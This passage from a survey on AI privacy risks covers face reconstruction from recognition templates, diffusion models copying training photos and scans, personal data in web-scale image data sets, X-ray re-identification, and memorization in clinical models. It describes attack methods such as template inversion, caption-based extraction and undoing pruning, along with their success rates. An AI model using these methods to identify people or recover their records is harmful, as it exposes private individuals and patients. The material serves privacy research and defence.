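Someone with a good likeness can run it through a face search engine, which looks for similar faces in photographs online. If the attacker already had the target's name and the target's photographs are online, the reconstruction adds almost nothing. It reveals far more if the attacker started with a staff number or an unlabeled template, because the search can turn an anonymous record into a named person. *GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) lists this kind of re-identification across platforms, along with identity theft, among the uses of leaked templates. Face search can't identify a person with no photographs online, but a stalker who knows only that person's name would learn from the reconstruction what they look like.

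A reconstruction could also help someone log in as the target. It doesn't have to look like the target to a person, as long as the system's score passes the threshold, so some of the pictures that Ho and colleagues dismiss as false successes might still fool the system they were reconstructed from. The target can't replace their face as they would a stolen password. The attacker must also get the system to accept the picture, for example by holding a print up to the camera. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could unlock many of the smartphones on sale. A system that checks for depth or movement would be harder to fool, and to unlock a phone the attacker also needs the phone.

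A reconstructed face does not show what the person did, where they were, who was with them or what they were wearing. The generator has made up whatever the model did not supply, possibly including the hair and skin. An attacker who runs a poor reconstruction through face search could also get the name of a stranger who happens to look like it and may have no connection to the system.

### Which systems resemble the experiments

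Wang and colleagues consider attacks on classifiers a poor match for current practice, because a classifier must be retrained whenever someone joins or leaves, while a template system only adds or deletes an entry. They name Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision as commercial services that store templates. Classifier inversion is therefore mainly a danger to people whose employer, school or club trained its own model on their named photographs. Most of the strong results also assume white-box access, which an attacker would get only if the organization published the model or lost it in a breach.

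Keeping a face classifier on its owner's server seems to protect people less than research suggested in 2015. That year, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that an attacker who saw only confidence scores would need 50 to 80 days per face against their more complex classifiers. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the faces reconstructed from even their simplest classifier unrecognizable. Some newer attacks work without scores. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack on a face classifier that returned only a label succeeded 73% of the time. The attacker makes small changes to a picture and watches when the label changes.

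Jin and colleagues countered this by classifying many noisy copies of each submitted picture and returning the most common answer, so small changes to the picture seldom affect the result. This cut the attack's success rate to as little as 4%. At a setting that cut it to 21%, the classifier was still 98.4% accurate, whereas training with differential privacy reduced accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection. The method requires extra computing for every query.

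Template systems match the experiments more closely, and databases of biometric data do leak. Wang and colleagues list breaches at the US border agency, the access-control system BioStar 2 and the Shanghai police, among others. Prabhakar and colleagues name the face search company Clearview, the identity service Smart-ID and cryptocurrency wallets among the services that keep templates. A thief might get templates through such breaches, but the breaches are not evidence that anyone has inverted them. The inversions described here were all researchers' experiments. A thief who gets photographs doesn't need to reconstruct a face, so inversion matters most where an organization has deleted the photographs and kept the templates, believing them to be anonymous.

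## Photographs reproduced by image generators

An image generator can sometimes output one of its training photographs, including the person's clothes, the room and anyone standing nearby. This reveals more than a face reconstructed from a recognition system, which is at best a likeness against an invented background.

Most of the generators that researchers have attacked are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program blends a picture *x* with random noise *ε*, and the model *f* has to estimate the noise from the blend:

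$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert \varepsilon - f(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

The number *a* runs from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (only noise). To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the model to remove the noise a little at a time. In a text-to-image generator, the model also receives each picture's caption during training, so a user can steer the result by typing a description.

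When an image is very noisy, the model has to fill in most of the picture from what it has stored. If a photograph appears often enough in training, storing it is a good way to reduce the error.

### The search for copies in Stable Diffusion

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) attacked Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million images. Testing every caption would have taken too much computation, so they selected the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training data. They generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in total.

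A generator starts from different noise each time, so it normally makes 500 different pictures from one caption. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorized photograph and compared it with the training images. They counted a copy if the typical difference between pixels was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.)

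By this rule the researchers found 94 copies, and near-copies they recognized by eye raised the total to 109. They found about one for every 3,200 captions they tried, and they had picked the captions that seemed most likely to produce copies. In 58% of the copies, the main subject was a recognizable person. One public figure's name alone was enough to produce her Wikipedia portrait almost unchanged.

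Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The search targeted repeated pictures, so it was very unlikely to find any others. The researchers therefore also tried to extract the 10,000 pictures that least resembled the rest, but recovered none.

Carlini and colleagues had more success with Imagen, a Google generator with 2 billion parameters that the public could not download. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most repeated pictures in its training data and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared there only once. Those three matter most for ordinary people, whose photographs seldom appear online a hundred times. They attributed their greater success with Imagen to its larger capacity and its longer training on a smaller data set.

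### Repetition, captions and small data sets

*From Modes to Memories* (2026) isolated the effect of repetition by training two copies of one small model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, and repeating 64 of the pictures between 2 and 800 times for one copy. Pictures that occurred at least eight times became fixed points, meaning that applying the model to them repeatedly returned the same picture. Pictures that occurred once drifted away from the original, as did pictures left out of training.

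*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Somepalli and colleagues, who found that captions matter about as much as repetition, and that generators without text input copy far less often. A distinctive caption can lead a generator to reproduce one particular picture. This also limits the attack, since a stranger has to guess a caption close to the original, though a name is easy to guess if the caption contains one.

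Removing duplicates before training reduces the copying of training images but does not stop it. When Carlini and colleagues removed about a tenth of CIFAR-10 as near-duplicates and trained again, the number of pictures they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that even systems with deduplicated training data reproduced pictures with only some parts changed, which makes the copies harder to detect. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4.

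The size of the data set matters too. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures, generated 500 images from each, and counted the copies.

| Training pictures | Copies among 500 generated images | Different training pictures copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
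| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Training the 1,000-picture model three times as long raised its count of copies from 2 to 24. These pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the thresholds would differ for full-size photographs. But small private collections, such as staff portraits or hospital scans, are again the most exposed.

### What has changed in newer generators

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) report in *Finding Dori* that more recent diffusion models memorize less because developers now remove more duplicates from their training data. The size of the reduction is unknown, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the only generator with a comprehensive public list of memorized pictures and a comparable test of its successors is not yet possible. Outsiders don't know what data many commercial generators were trained on.

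Stricter statistics have also reduced older counts of memorized pictures. Majhi and Bagchi rechecked 61 pictures that a benchmark lists as memorized by Stable Diffusion and confirmed 36, allowing for about 5% false alarms. They confirmed 46 with a test that picks up occasional copying, so a user might need many attempts to get a copy of some pictures.

However, *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) tested generators that build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and found that they leak more training data than diffusion models. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety evaluation, found more memorization in later versions of Stable Diffusion than in earlier ones. It also found that generators retained what things look like much more strongly than exact pixels. This matters for faces, because a new picture can show a real person without copying a training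 photo exactly.

### Likenesses without a copied photograph

Carlini and colleagues counted a generated picture as a copy only if it matched a training photograph. When they asked Stable Diffusion for Barack Obama, it produced an obvious likeness that matched none, so they did not count it. They noted that such a picture could still harm someone's privacy.

In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) had already studied such likenesses in generative adversarial networks, the kind of generator behind a popular website of faces that supposedly belong to nobody. They generated faces and used face recognition to look for the same people in the training data. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces*, they often found several photographs of a real person who seemed to match. People with many photographs in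 the training data were especially exposed.

A generated face can match a real photograph by chance, so such matches need a baseline. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, examined nine collections of generated faces, which developers use to train recognition systems without real people's photographs. The usual test counts a generated face as a leak if it resembles any real photograph closely enough, with the threshold set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers gives a false match. Against two large collections of real photographs, the test counted nearly every generated face as a leak, even when its generator had never used those photographs. One of the two collections has 494,000 pictures, so hundreds of false matches per face would be unsurprising.

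Borsukiewicz and colleagues instead compared how closely generated faces resemble real people with how closely real people resemble one another. On their scale, 50 means equally close, and only three of the nine collections scored higher, at 57, 69 and 93. The highest-scoring collection contained copies of real photographs, five for each supposedly invented person. Without these copies, it still scored about 89. Some of the matches from 2021 may therefore have been chance resemblances, but generated faces can stay too close to real ones.

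*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether typing a person's name into an image generator brings up their face. It used the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from celebrities to people hardly anyone looks up, along with a similar-looking made-up name for each. If a generator has memorized someone, its pictures for the name should keep showing one distinctive face. Otherwise, the pictures should vary and resemble those for other unfamiliar names.

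On Stable Diffusion XL, this test scored 0.86 at telling real names from made-up ones, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.95 for the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, scores on the four models tested were between 0.41 and 0.56. For these people, as for invented names, the generators seem to have made up a face from whatever the name suggested. Models from the FLUX.1 family reproduced even celebrities less faithfully. Most private people are less well known than anyone on Wikipedia, so a picture generated from such a person's name probably shows nobody in particular, though someone who sees it may still believe it shows that person.

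### Who is in the training data

The training data for image generators includes pictures of a great many private people, whether or not a generator can reproduce them. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen all trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. It lists about 5 billion web links to pictures, with their captions.

In 2022, a digital artist used a website that searches the LAION-5B dataset and found two photographs of herself. Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* reports that her doctor had taken them almost a decade earlier, after procedures for a genetic disorder. She had explicitly refused permission to share them, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022).

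Human Rights Watch (2024) found identifiable photographs of children in the data set. One shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, in front of a mural, with a caption giving their full names, ages and preschool. Scripps News puts the totals at 170 photographs of Brazilian children and 190 of Australian children, from a review of less than 0.0001% of the data set, or at most about 5,000 entries. Finding so many children in so few entries suggests a targeted search, so the totals are not a sound basis for estimating how many children appear in the whole data set.

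An audit does allow estimates for a newer collection, DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned pictures that overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, used software to flag possible personal details, and checked the flagged pictures by hand.

The researchers found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licenses, passports, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of a child who lay unconscious in a hospital bed. The researchers also confirmed that 168 résumés belonged to real people by matching them to online profiles, which implies at least 136,000 such résumés in the full collection. Many of the résumés disclosed a home or work address, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record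 or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but users can switch this off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face-detection software missed at least 100 million pictures containing faces.

### Exposure in the data set and exposure by the model

For most of these people, the data set is a bigger danger than the model. Anyone who downloads it can search the captions for a name and follow the link to the photograph, even if it appears only once. Extracting a picture from a generator usually requires many duplicates and a suitable caption. The audit of CommonPool examined the data and did not try to extract a résumé or passport from any model. It found that 20 of the 168 résumés were duplicated across image-hosting sites, which adds to the risk of memorization, but there is no evidence that any had a hundred copies.

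Hong and colleagues argue that the data set can do harm even though the pictures were already online. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy is breached when information flows against the norms of the setting it came from. A patient lets a doctor take a photograph for her treatment, and a job seeker sends a résumé to employers. Collecting the photograph and the résumé into a searchable list breaks those norms and removes the protection of being hard to find. In the artist's case, the first breach happened when the photographs left the clinic's control, before anyone built a data set or a model.

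An image generator's copy of a photograph matters most when the original is no longer available. If a family takes down a child's photograph, a generator that memorized it could still output it to someone who never had the data set. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody appeared to have suffered immediate harm from such leaks. They had extracted only pictures that were already public.

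### Removing a photograph

LAION promised to remove the links to the children's photographs, but told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were mainly responsible for taking the pictures off the internet. It also disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. Researchers had extracted near-exact copies of training images from Stable Diffusion the year before, though LAION may well be right about a picture that appeared online only once.

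Families cannot remove their pictures from training data on their own. Hong and colleagues traced a document showing a social security number to a social media account that apparently belonged to its owner, but CommonPool had collected the document from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. When a link stops working, its caption stays in the list. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links they tried no longer worked, but people had downloaded DataComp's data sets 2.2 million times, and some of them may still have the pictures.

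Removing pictures from LAION's list protects people from models trained later on the cleaned version. Models trained earlier stay the same unless their developers change them. By September 2024, LAION had removed the children's pictures reported by Human Rights Watch, but Human Rights Watch said that existing models "cannot forget" them.

Retraining a large generator without the picture costs millions of dollars. A cheaper method is pruning, which deletes the few parameters that seem responsible for a copy. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two pruning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using captions that made the unpruned model reproduce 98% of a set of memorized pictures. After pruning, the same captions reproduced 20% with one method and none with the other. When the researchers adjusted the numerical form in which the model receives a caption, the pruned models reproduced 99% and 72% of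 the pictures, respectively. The same procedure almost never produced a picture that the model had not memorized.

The researchers needed the picture itself to make these adjustments, so a stranger could not use the method to discover an unknown photograph. But the method shows that pruning had left the pictures in the model. Further training aimed at specific pictures removed them, provided the developer knew which ones to target. If people have already downloaded a generator, their copies keep the pictures until they replace them with the repaired version.

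## Hospital records and medical scans in AI models

Before hospitals share patient records for training a model, they normally remove names, addresses and record numbers. This de-identified data may still be traceable to a person.

A medical history is a list of events in order, and few people have the same list. Suppose a woman breaks a wrist in March, has a baby in June and starts a rare drug in September. Someone who knows these three facts, perhaps from her posts online, can search nameless records for the only one that contains them all. The rest of that record may include a diagnosis she has told nobody about. Removing the events too would prevent this search, but would leave researchers with nothing to study.

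### Recognizing a person from an X-ray

A chest X-ray shows the ribs, collarbones and lungs, whose shapes differ from person to person. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network was right on 95.6% of test pairs, half of which were true matches. One version recognized 97% of matching pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New illnesses made almost no difference to the results.

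Finding one patient in a large collection is harder than judging whether two X-rays come from the same person. The network wrongly matched about 1.8% of pairs of strangers, so in a collection of 100,000 pictures it would produce some 1,800 false matches. Ranking the pictures by how closely they resembled a given X-ray worked much better. The top picture came from the same patient 99.6% of the time, and up to 94% of the time in collections from other sources. An attacker would then have whatever the collection lists beside that picture, such as diagnoses. But the attacker must start with an X-ray of a known person who has another picture in the collection.

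Radiologists are much worse than software at recognizing a patient from an X-ray. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists each read ten chest X-rays labeled with invented names. At least a day later, they saw twelve more, six of which were new images of patients from the first set. They said they remembered half of the returning patients, but also 20% of the patients they had never seen. They recalled a patient's correct name or position in the earlier sequence in 5 of 396 readings. A hospital therefore can't treat its own doctors' failure to recognize a patient as proof that an X-ray is anonymous.

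### What a partial history brings out of a model

Many hospital records are sequences of standard codes, one for each diagnosis, drug, procedure or lab test. Developers train models to predict the next code in a patient's history, as a language model predicts the next word, and use them to forecast events such as a readmission. Someone who has part of a patient's history can also enter it into the model and see which codes the model predicts next.

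In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether EHRMamba2 would reveal sensitive diagnoses of patients in its training data. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified American hospital records. The researchers entered either a patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record, leaving out any code that directly concerned the condition they were looking for. The model generated many possible continuations for each patient, and the researchers flagged the patient if a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

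In the table, the first number in each cell is the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The numbers in brackets show how many of the flags were correct.

| Information entered | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 (no flags) | 0.62 (no flags) | 0.60 (no flags) |
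| First 10 codes | 0.67 (6 of 17) | 0.71 (49 of 105) | 0.67 (8 of 9) |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 (8 of 18) | 0.72 (41 of 69) | 0.68 (11 of 15) |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 (23 of 56) | 0.75 (162 of 281) | 0.72 (202 of 280) |

Age alone revealed almost nothing. With 50 codes, 41% to 72% of the flags were right, although only 5% to 7% of patients had that kind of diagnosis. The model still missed most of these patients, flagging only 8% of those with a substance-abuse diagnosis and 2% of those with one of the infectious diseases.

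A correct flag may come from ordinary medical inference. The codes entered for one patient included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had briefly visited the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, and the researchers saw nothing in the record to justify it. But 31% barely passes their threshold, and drinking is a well-known cause of falls.

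To check flags like this one, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If the model had stored one person's record, a small change should have disrupted the prediction. In the alcohol-abuse case they show, the prediction stayed much the same for people of similar age and became less likely for older people, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern.

Other tests on the same model also found little leakage. The continuations closest to a patient's real record consisted mostly of routine lab tests with normal results, which are unlikely to embarrass anyone. Membership inference could not reliably tell which of 10,000 records came from the training group and which from the test group, even when the researchers entered long stretches of each record.

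The table has no baseline. It covers only patients in the training data, and any competent predictor does better with 50 codes than with 10.

### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) supplied such a baseline for a similar model in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on the coded histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and kept other patients' records out of training. They chose 300 patients with a depression diagnosis from each group. For each patient, they gave the model the shortest opening part of the record that matched no other patient in the training data, leaving out the depression code. The model wrote 20 continuations per patient, and the researchers counted how many contained a depression diagnosis.

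The researchers also ran the test on patients who had never been diagnosed with depression, since a model that predicts depression for every patient would appear to expose those who have it.

| Continuations that included depression | Patients in the training data | Patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Patients without it | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The columns show no effect of having been in the training data that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The rows show that the opening of a record reveals a little about any patient. About 12% of patients in the collection were diagnosed with depression. If a single continuation mentions depression, the probability that the patient has it rises only to about 17%, and it rises about as much for a patient the model never trained on.

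Depression was a cautious choice for this test, and the short prompts gave the attack little information. About a third of the patients with depression were diagnosed so late in their history that the generated text may not have reached the diagnosis. In another test, the researchers entered up to 400 consecutive events and had the model predict the next 100. Its predictions were only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for patients in its training data than for other patients.

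Medical events are partly predictable, so even a good comparison group can't completely separate what a model memorized from what it inferred. The researchers therefore trained a second copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. As with the random strings that Morris and colleagues used, a model can predict the label only by storing it. Such planted information is called a canary.

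Early in training, the model's score for matching training patients to their labels was 0.512, where 0.5 is chance. It later rose to 0.549, while the score for patients outside the training data stayed at 0.5. With so many patients, the difference is far too large to be luck, so the model did retain something about individuals, but only faintly. At the point where the model predicted new records best, it gave a probability above 75% to the correct label for just one of the 228,508 patients, and to the wrong label for one other.

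A finding of almost no memorization could also mean that the test doesn't work. To rule this out, the researchers deliberately overfitted a model by training it on only 1,000 patients until it memorized their records. The test then gave the correct label more than 75% probability for 979 of the 1,000 patients, and remained at chance for everyone else. So the test can detect strong memorization, and the full-sized model didn't show it.

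### Doctors' notes

Notes in ordinary language contain details that codes leave out, such as what a patient's daughter told the doctor. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3, an openly published language model, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. Its first suggestion was right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning.

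The researchers also gave the model the opening of training records and checked whether it continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. It did so for 2.3% of records when given the first 50 tokens and for 28% when given the first 500. Before fine-tuning, the same model did so for 7% of records when given 500 tokens, presumably because hospital notes are full of stock phrases. So about a quarter of the matches with 500-token prompts did not come from memorizing these patients' records.

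The fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 identifying details across 10,000 outputs, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers confirmed each one against the patient's notes. They had deliberately left these details in the training records, so the count doesn't apply directly to a model trained on de-identified notes. The names may include those of doctors, as in the paper's example.

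Removing identifiers would not have solved the problem entirely. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original notes and found 98 further sensitive details that are not standard identifiers, including 19 mentions of matters such as drug or alcohol use. They also found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, though 23 of these were only the patient's sex, which anyone could guess correctly about half the time.

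Some available medical language models also retain notes. Me-LLaMA's developers further trained Llama 2, a general model, on medical text that included notes from MIMIC-III, an older research collection. When Li and colleagues entered 50 tokens of a note from that collection, Me-LLaMA continued with 30 matching tokens 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2.

Careful training reduces copying from patient records but doesn't prevent it. Li and colleagues saved a copy of a second fine-tuned model after each pass through the records. Copying had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass, while the model was still improving at diagnosis. It was most accurate after the seventh pass, when 7.5% of its outputs contained a copied passage. After three more passes, the share was 11.6%.

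### Scans that image generators copy

An attacker may not need to query a model to obtain a patient's scan. Hospitals that can't share their scans sometimes train a diffusion model on them and publish the scans it generates, assuming that these don't show real patients. If a generated scan is a copy of one in the training data, the hospital has published a real patient's scan.

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on four collections of scans and had each model generate as many scans as it had trained on. A separate network then compared the generated scans with the originals, allowing for rotation, flipping and changes in contrast. On average across all experiments, the models copied 37% of the training scans, and 69% of the generated scans were copies. The table shows the results with MONAI,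 the software that produced the best images.

| Collection | Training scans | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, sections of heart arteries | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| MRI, knee | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| MRI, brain | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray, chest | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Scans of different people can look alike, so the researchers also checked scans that the models had never trained on. Their method wrongly counted 2.2% of these brain scans and 5.9% of these chest X-rays as copied. These rates are far below those in the table, so most of the copying is real.

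Few of the copied X-rays were exact. Two radiologists graded 50 of them, and each rejected 6 as not being copies. One judged 6 to be exact copies and the other 13. The rest differed in details such as missing small blood vessels. The CT copies were closer, with one radiologist judging 16 of 25 exact and the other 22. Dar and colleagues point out that an attacker could connect a copy with a named patient using X-ray matching like that developed by Packhäuser and colleagues. The copy would have to preserve enough of the anatomy, and Dar and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

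Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the training scans reduced the share of chest X-rays copied from 32.6% to 5.6%, but the share of CT scans copied fell only from 40.5% to 36%. These changes also made some of the generated images worse. A larger training set lowers the risk to each patient, though not necessarily the number of patients affected. When the researchers increased the number of X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000 and kept the number of training passes the same, the share copied fell from over half to 17.7%, but the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

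*RELICT-NI* (Aydin, Koch and colleagues, 2025) found that generated head CTs were much more likely to replicate training scans than generated scans of the arteries at the base of the brain. Two expert raters compared 50 of each with the most similar training scans and judged 45 of the head CTs to be replicas, but only 5 of the artery scans. Software calibrated on the raters' decisions flagged 905 of another 1,000 generated head CTs as replicas.

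These results can't show whether CT scans are riskier than vessel scans, because the two models differed in almost every way. The CT model was a large diffusion model trained on 774 scans from 387 patients, each scanned twice within a day, so the data contained two nearly identical scans of every patient. The vessel model was a generative adversarial network trained on 1,782 scans from seven data sets. The raters may also have missed some vessel replicas, because they compared each of the 50 images only with the training scan that was closest pixel by pixel. Other measures of similarity gave a different closest scan for every image.

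### Why unusual patients are more exposed

An average over thousands of patients can hide a few who are badly exposed. To measure the risk to each patient separately, researchers train many models, each on a random half of the patients. Every patient is then in the training data of about half the models, and the researchers compare how confidently the two sets of models reach the right diagnosis for that patient:

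$$\theta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the average confidence of the models trained with or without the patient's record, *σ* measures how much the models in each set vary, and Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A result of 0.5 means the patient's record made no difference, while a result near 1 means an attacker could almost always tell whether the patient was in the training data.

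A patient with an ordinary case of pneumonia will score close to 0.5, because the models learn the same thing from hundreds of similar patients. If a patient's X-ray looks like nobody else's, only the models trained on that X-ray are likely to classify it correctly. Such patients are the one-off examples in Feldman's explanation of memorization.

Moritz Knolle and colleagues used this test on medical imaging models at scale in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026). *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports that Knolle's team found the risk concentrated in a small share of patients and higher in larger models. Some groups were overrepresented among these patients, partly because of the groups' size. A later paper by Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), describes the heavily affected groups as those underrepresented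 in the training data.

Askari and Golnari repeated the test on chest X-rays and found that a patient's exposure depended on how unusual their images were, how large the trained part of the model was, and how long it trained. It did not depend on how clearly the model's internal representation of an X-ray showed the patient's sex, race or age, since erasing that information left the leak unchanged. With a large final stage, 59.6% of patients scored at least 0.9, compared with 1.4% with a simple final stage that was just as accurate on new patients. The 59.6% figure is probably an upper limit, because the underlying network's developers had already trained it on the same X-ray collection.

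Unusual patients are also easier to identify once a record leaks. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of people over 85, who make up about 5% of the MIMIC collection. If a leaked record describes a 97-year-old woman with a rare blood disease, those details alone may be enough to identify her.

A personal detail left in a scan by mistake can make an ordinary patient's record unusual. In 2017, Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication because they still contained personal information, according to Packhäuser and colleagues. In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) found that a network can memorize a name left on a single training image. In a simplified experiment, they gave one data point a distinctive value in a field that was zero for all the others, and 82.6% of the networks memorized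 it. When the other points had random values in that field, 41.4% did. A model may therefore be more likely to memorize a name if it is the only one left in the training data than if it is one of many.

### Who could hold enough of a record

Attacks on record models depend on what the attacker already has. Hospital staff and the insurer that paid the bills are among the few who can supply the first 50 codes of somebody's hospital history, but they can usually look up the diagnosis without a model. A stranger may know only an age, which revealed almost nothing in the 2025 experiment. The concern is people who have part of the record and want the rest, such as a former husband with his wife's old prescriptions, an employer with a file of sick notes, or a thief who has stolen a pharmacy's data.

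Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, sort possible leaks by what a person must already know and what the model adds. In one of their hypothetical cases, a user who knows nothing about any patient asks a public image generator for an ordinary brain scan and receives a near-copy of a real patient's scan. In another, a researcher uses a tissue slide from a known patient to find out that the patient was in a breast cancer data set.

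The most worrying case for hospital records involves no deliberate attack. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge notes that still contain names. While a doctor is writing one patient's note, the model could suggest a line from another patient's, including a name and phone number, and the doctor could accept it. Hospital models are likely to leak this way because staff routinely enter long stretches of real records, which brought out the most text in experiments by Li and colleagues. The person who sees the detail normally has a duty of confidentiality, but the line may then be passed on with the note.

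Strangers, by contrast, mostly have access to publicly released models, which developers usually train on de-identified data. Tonekaboni and colleagues also note that an ordinary data breach is often an easier way to get medical information than attacking a model.

### When a contributor returns as a patient

A model that memorizes a patient's records can harm that patient even if the records never leak. Knolle and colleagues studied people whose old records had helped train a diagnostic model and who later became its patients. For example, a man whose three normal heart tracings were in the training data might come to the hospital years later with a heart attack. His new tracing would resemble his old ones in many ways, so the model might lean towards the normal result it memorized. The researchers call this memorization bias.

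Researchers split patients' records by date and trained 200 models on the earlier ones, each on a random half of the patients. They then tested whether models trained on a patient's earlier records made different predictions on that patient's later records than models trained without that patient's data. They did this with heart tracings, chest X-rays and emergency department records.

Most later predictions hardly changed, but some moved by more than 70 percentage points. Among 65,402 later emergency department records, the effect was statistically significant in 2.25% with a random forest, a common method that combines many decision trees, and in 0.04% with logistic regression, a much simpler formula. When the researchers sorted the models into two sets at random, no record showed a significant difference. In one large collection of heart tracings, the effect was still detectable in some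 patients more than 25 years after their last training record.

Models that had trained on patients' old records were more accurate for patients whose health had stayed the same, but they more often missed conditions that were absent from those records. A trial that counted all returning patients together could therefore make such a model look better than it is.

The number of extra missed diagnoses in the simulation was modest, and the researchers had chosen records with more new conditions than a clinic would normally see. They also tested the models without a doctor, who might have caught the mistakes. But it is common to use a model on the population that supplied its training data. Germany's breast screening program, for example, uses an AI system trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. The researchers did not test that system.

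If a hospital knew which returning patients' data had trained a model, it could protect them by reading their scans without the model. De-identification makes these patients hard to identify because it removes names from the training data. Membership inference could find some of them, but it requires a great deal of computing, and any patient it missed would remain at risk.

Differential privacy worked when it protected all of a patient's records together. The usual version protects each record separately, so a person with ten heart tracings is treated as ten separate records. Even with a privacy budget of 1, predictions on many later records shifted. When Knolle and colleagues limited the influence of each patient instead, at most two later records were affected at any budget they tried, up to 1,000. The protected models were less accurate on new patients, partly because the researchers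 had kept only one record per person to make the method work.

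## Email addresses and phone numbers extracted from language models

Much of the web text that language models are trained on contains names, email addresses and phone numbers, unlike de-identified hospital records. Since 2020, researchers have got several models to reproduce such details. They disagree about how many of these details the models had memorized and how many anyone could have guessed from the prompt.

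### Three early attacks

Until 2020, extraction had worked only on small models trained in artificial conditions, or for attackers who already knew which secret they were looking for. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. They generated 600,000 passages with the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and then had to find the ones copied from the training data without reading them all.

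A model tends to find its training text unusually predictable. Researchers measure this by perplexity:

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

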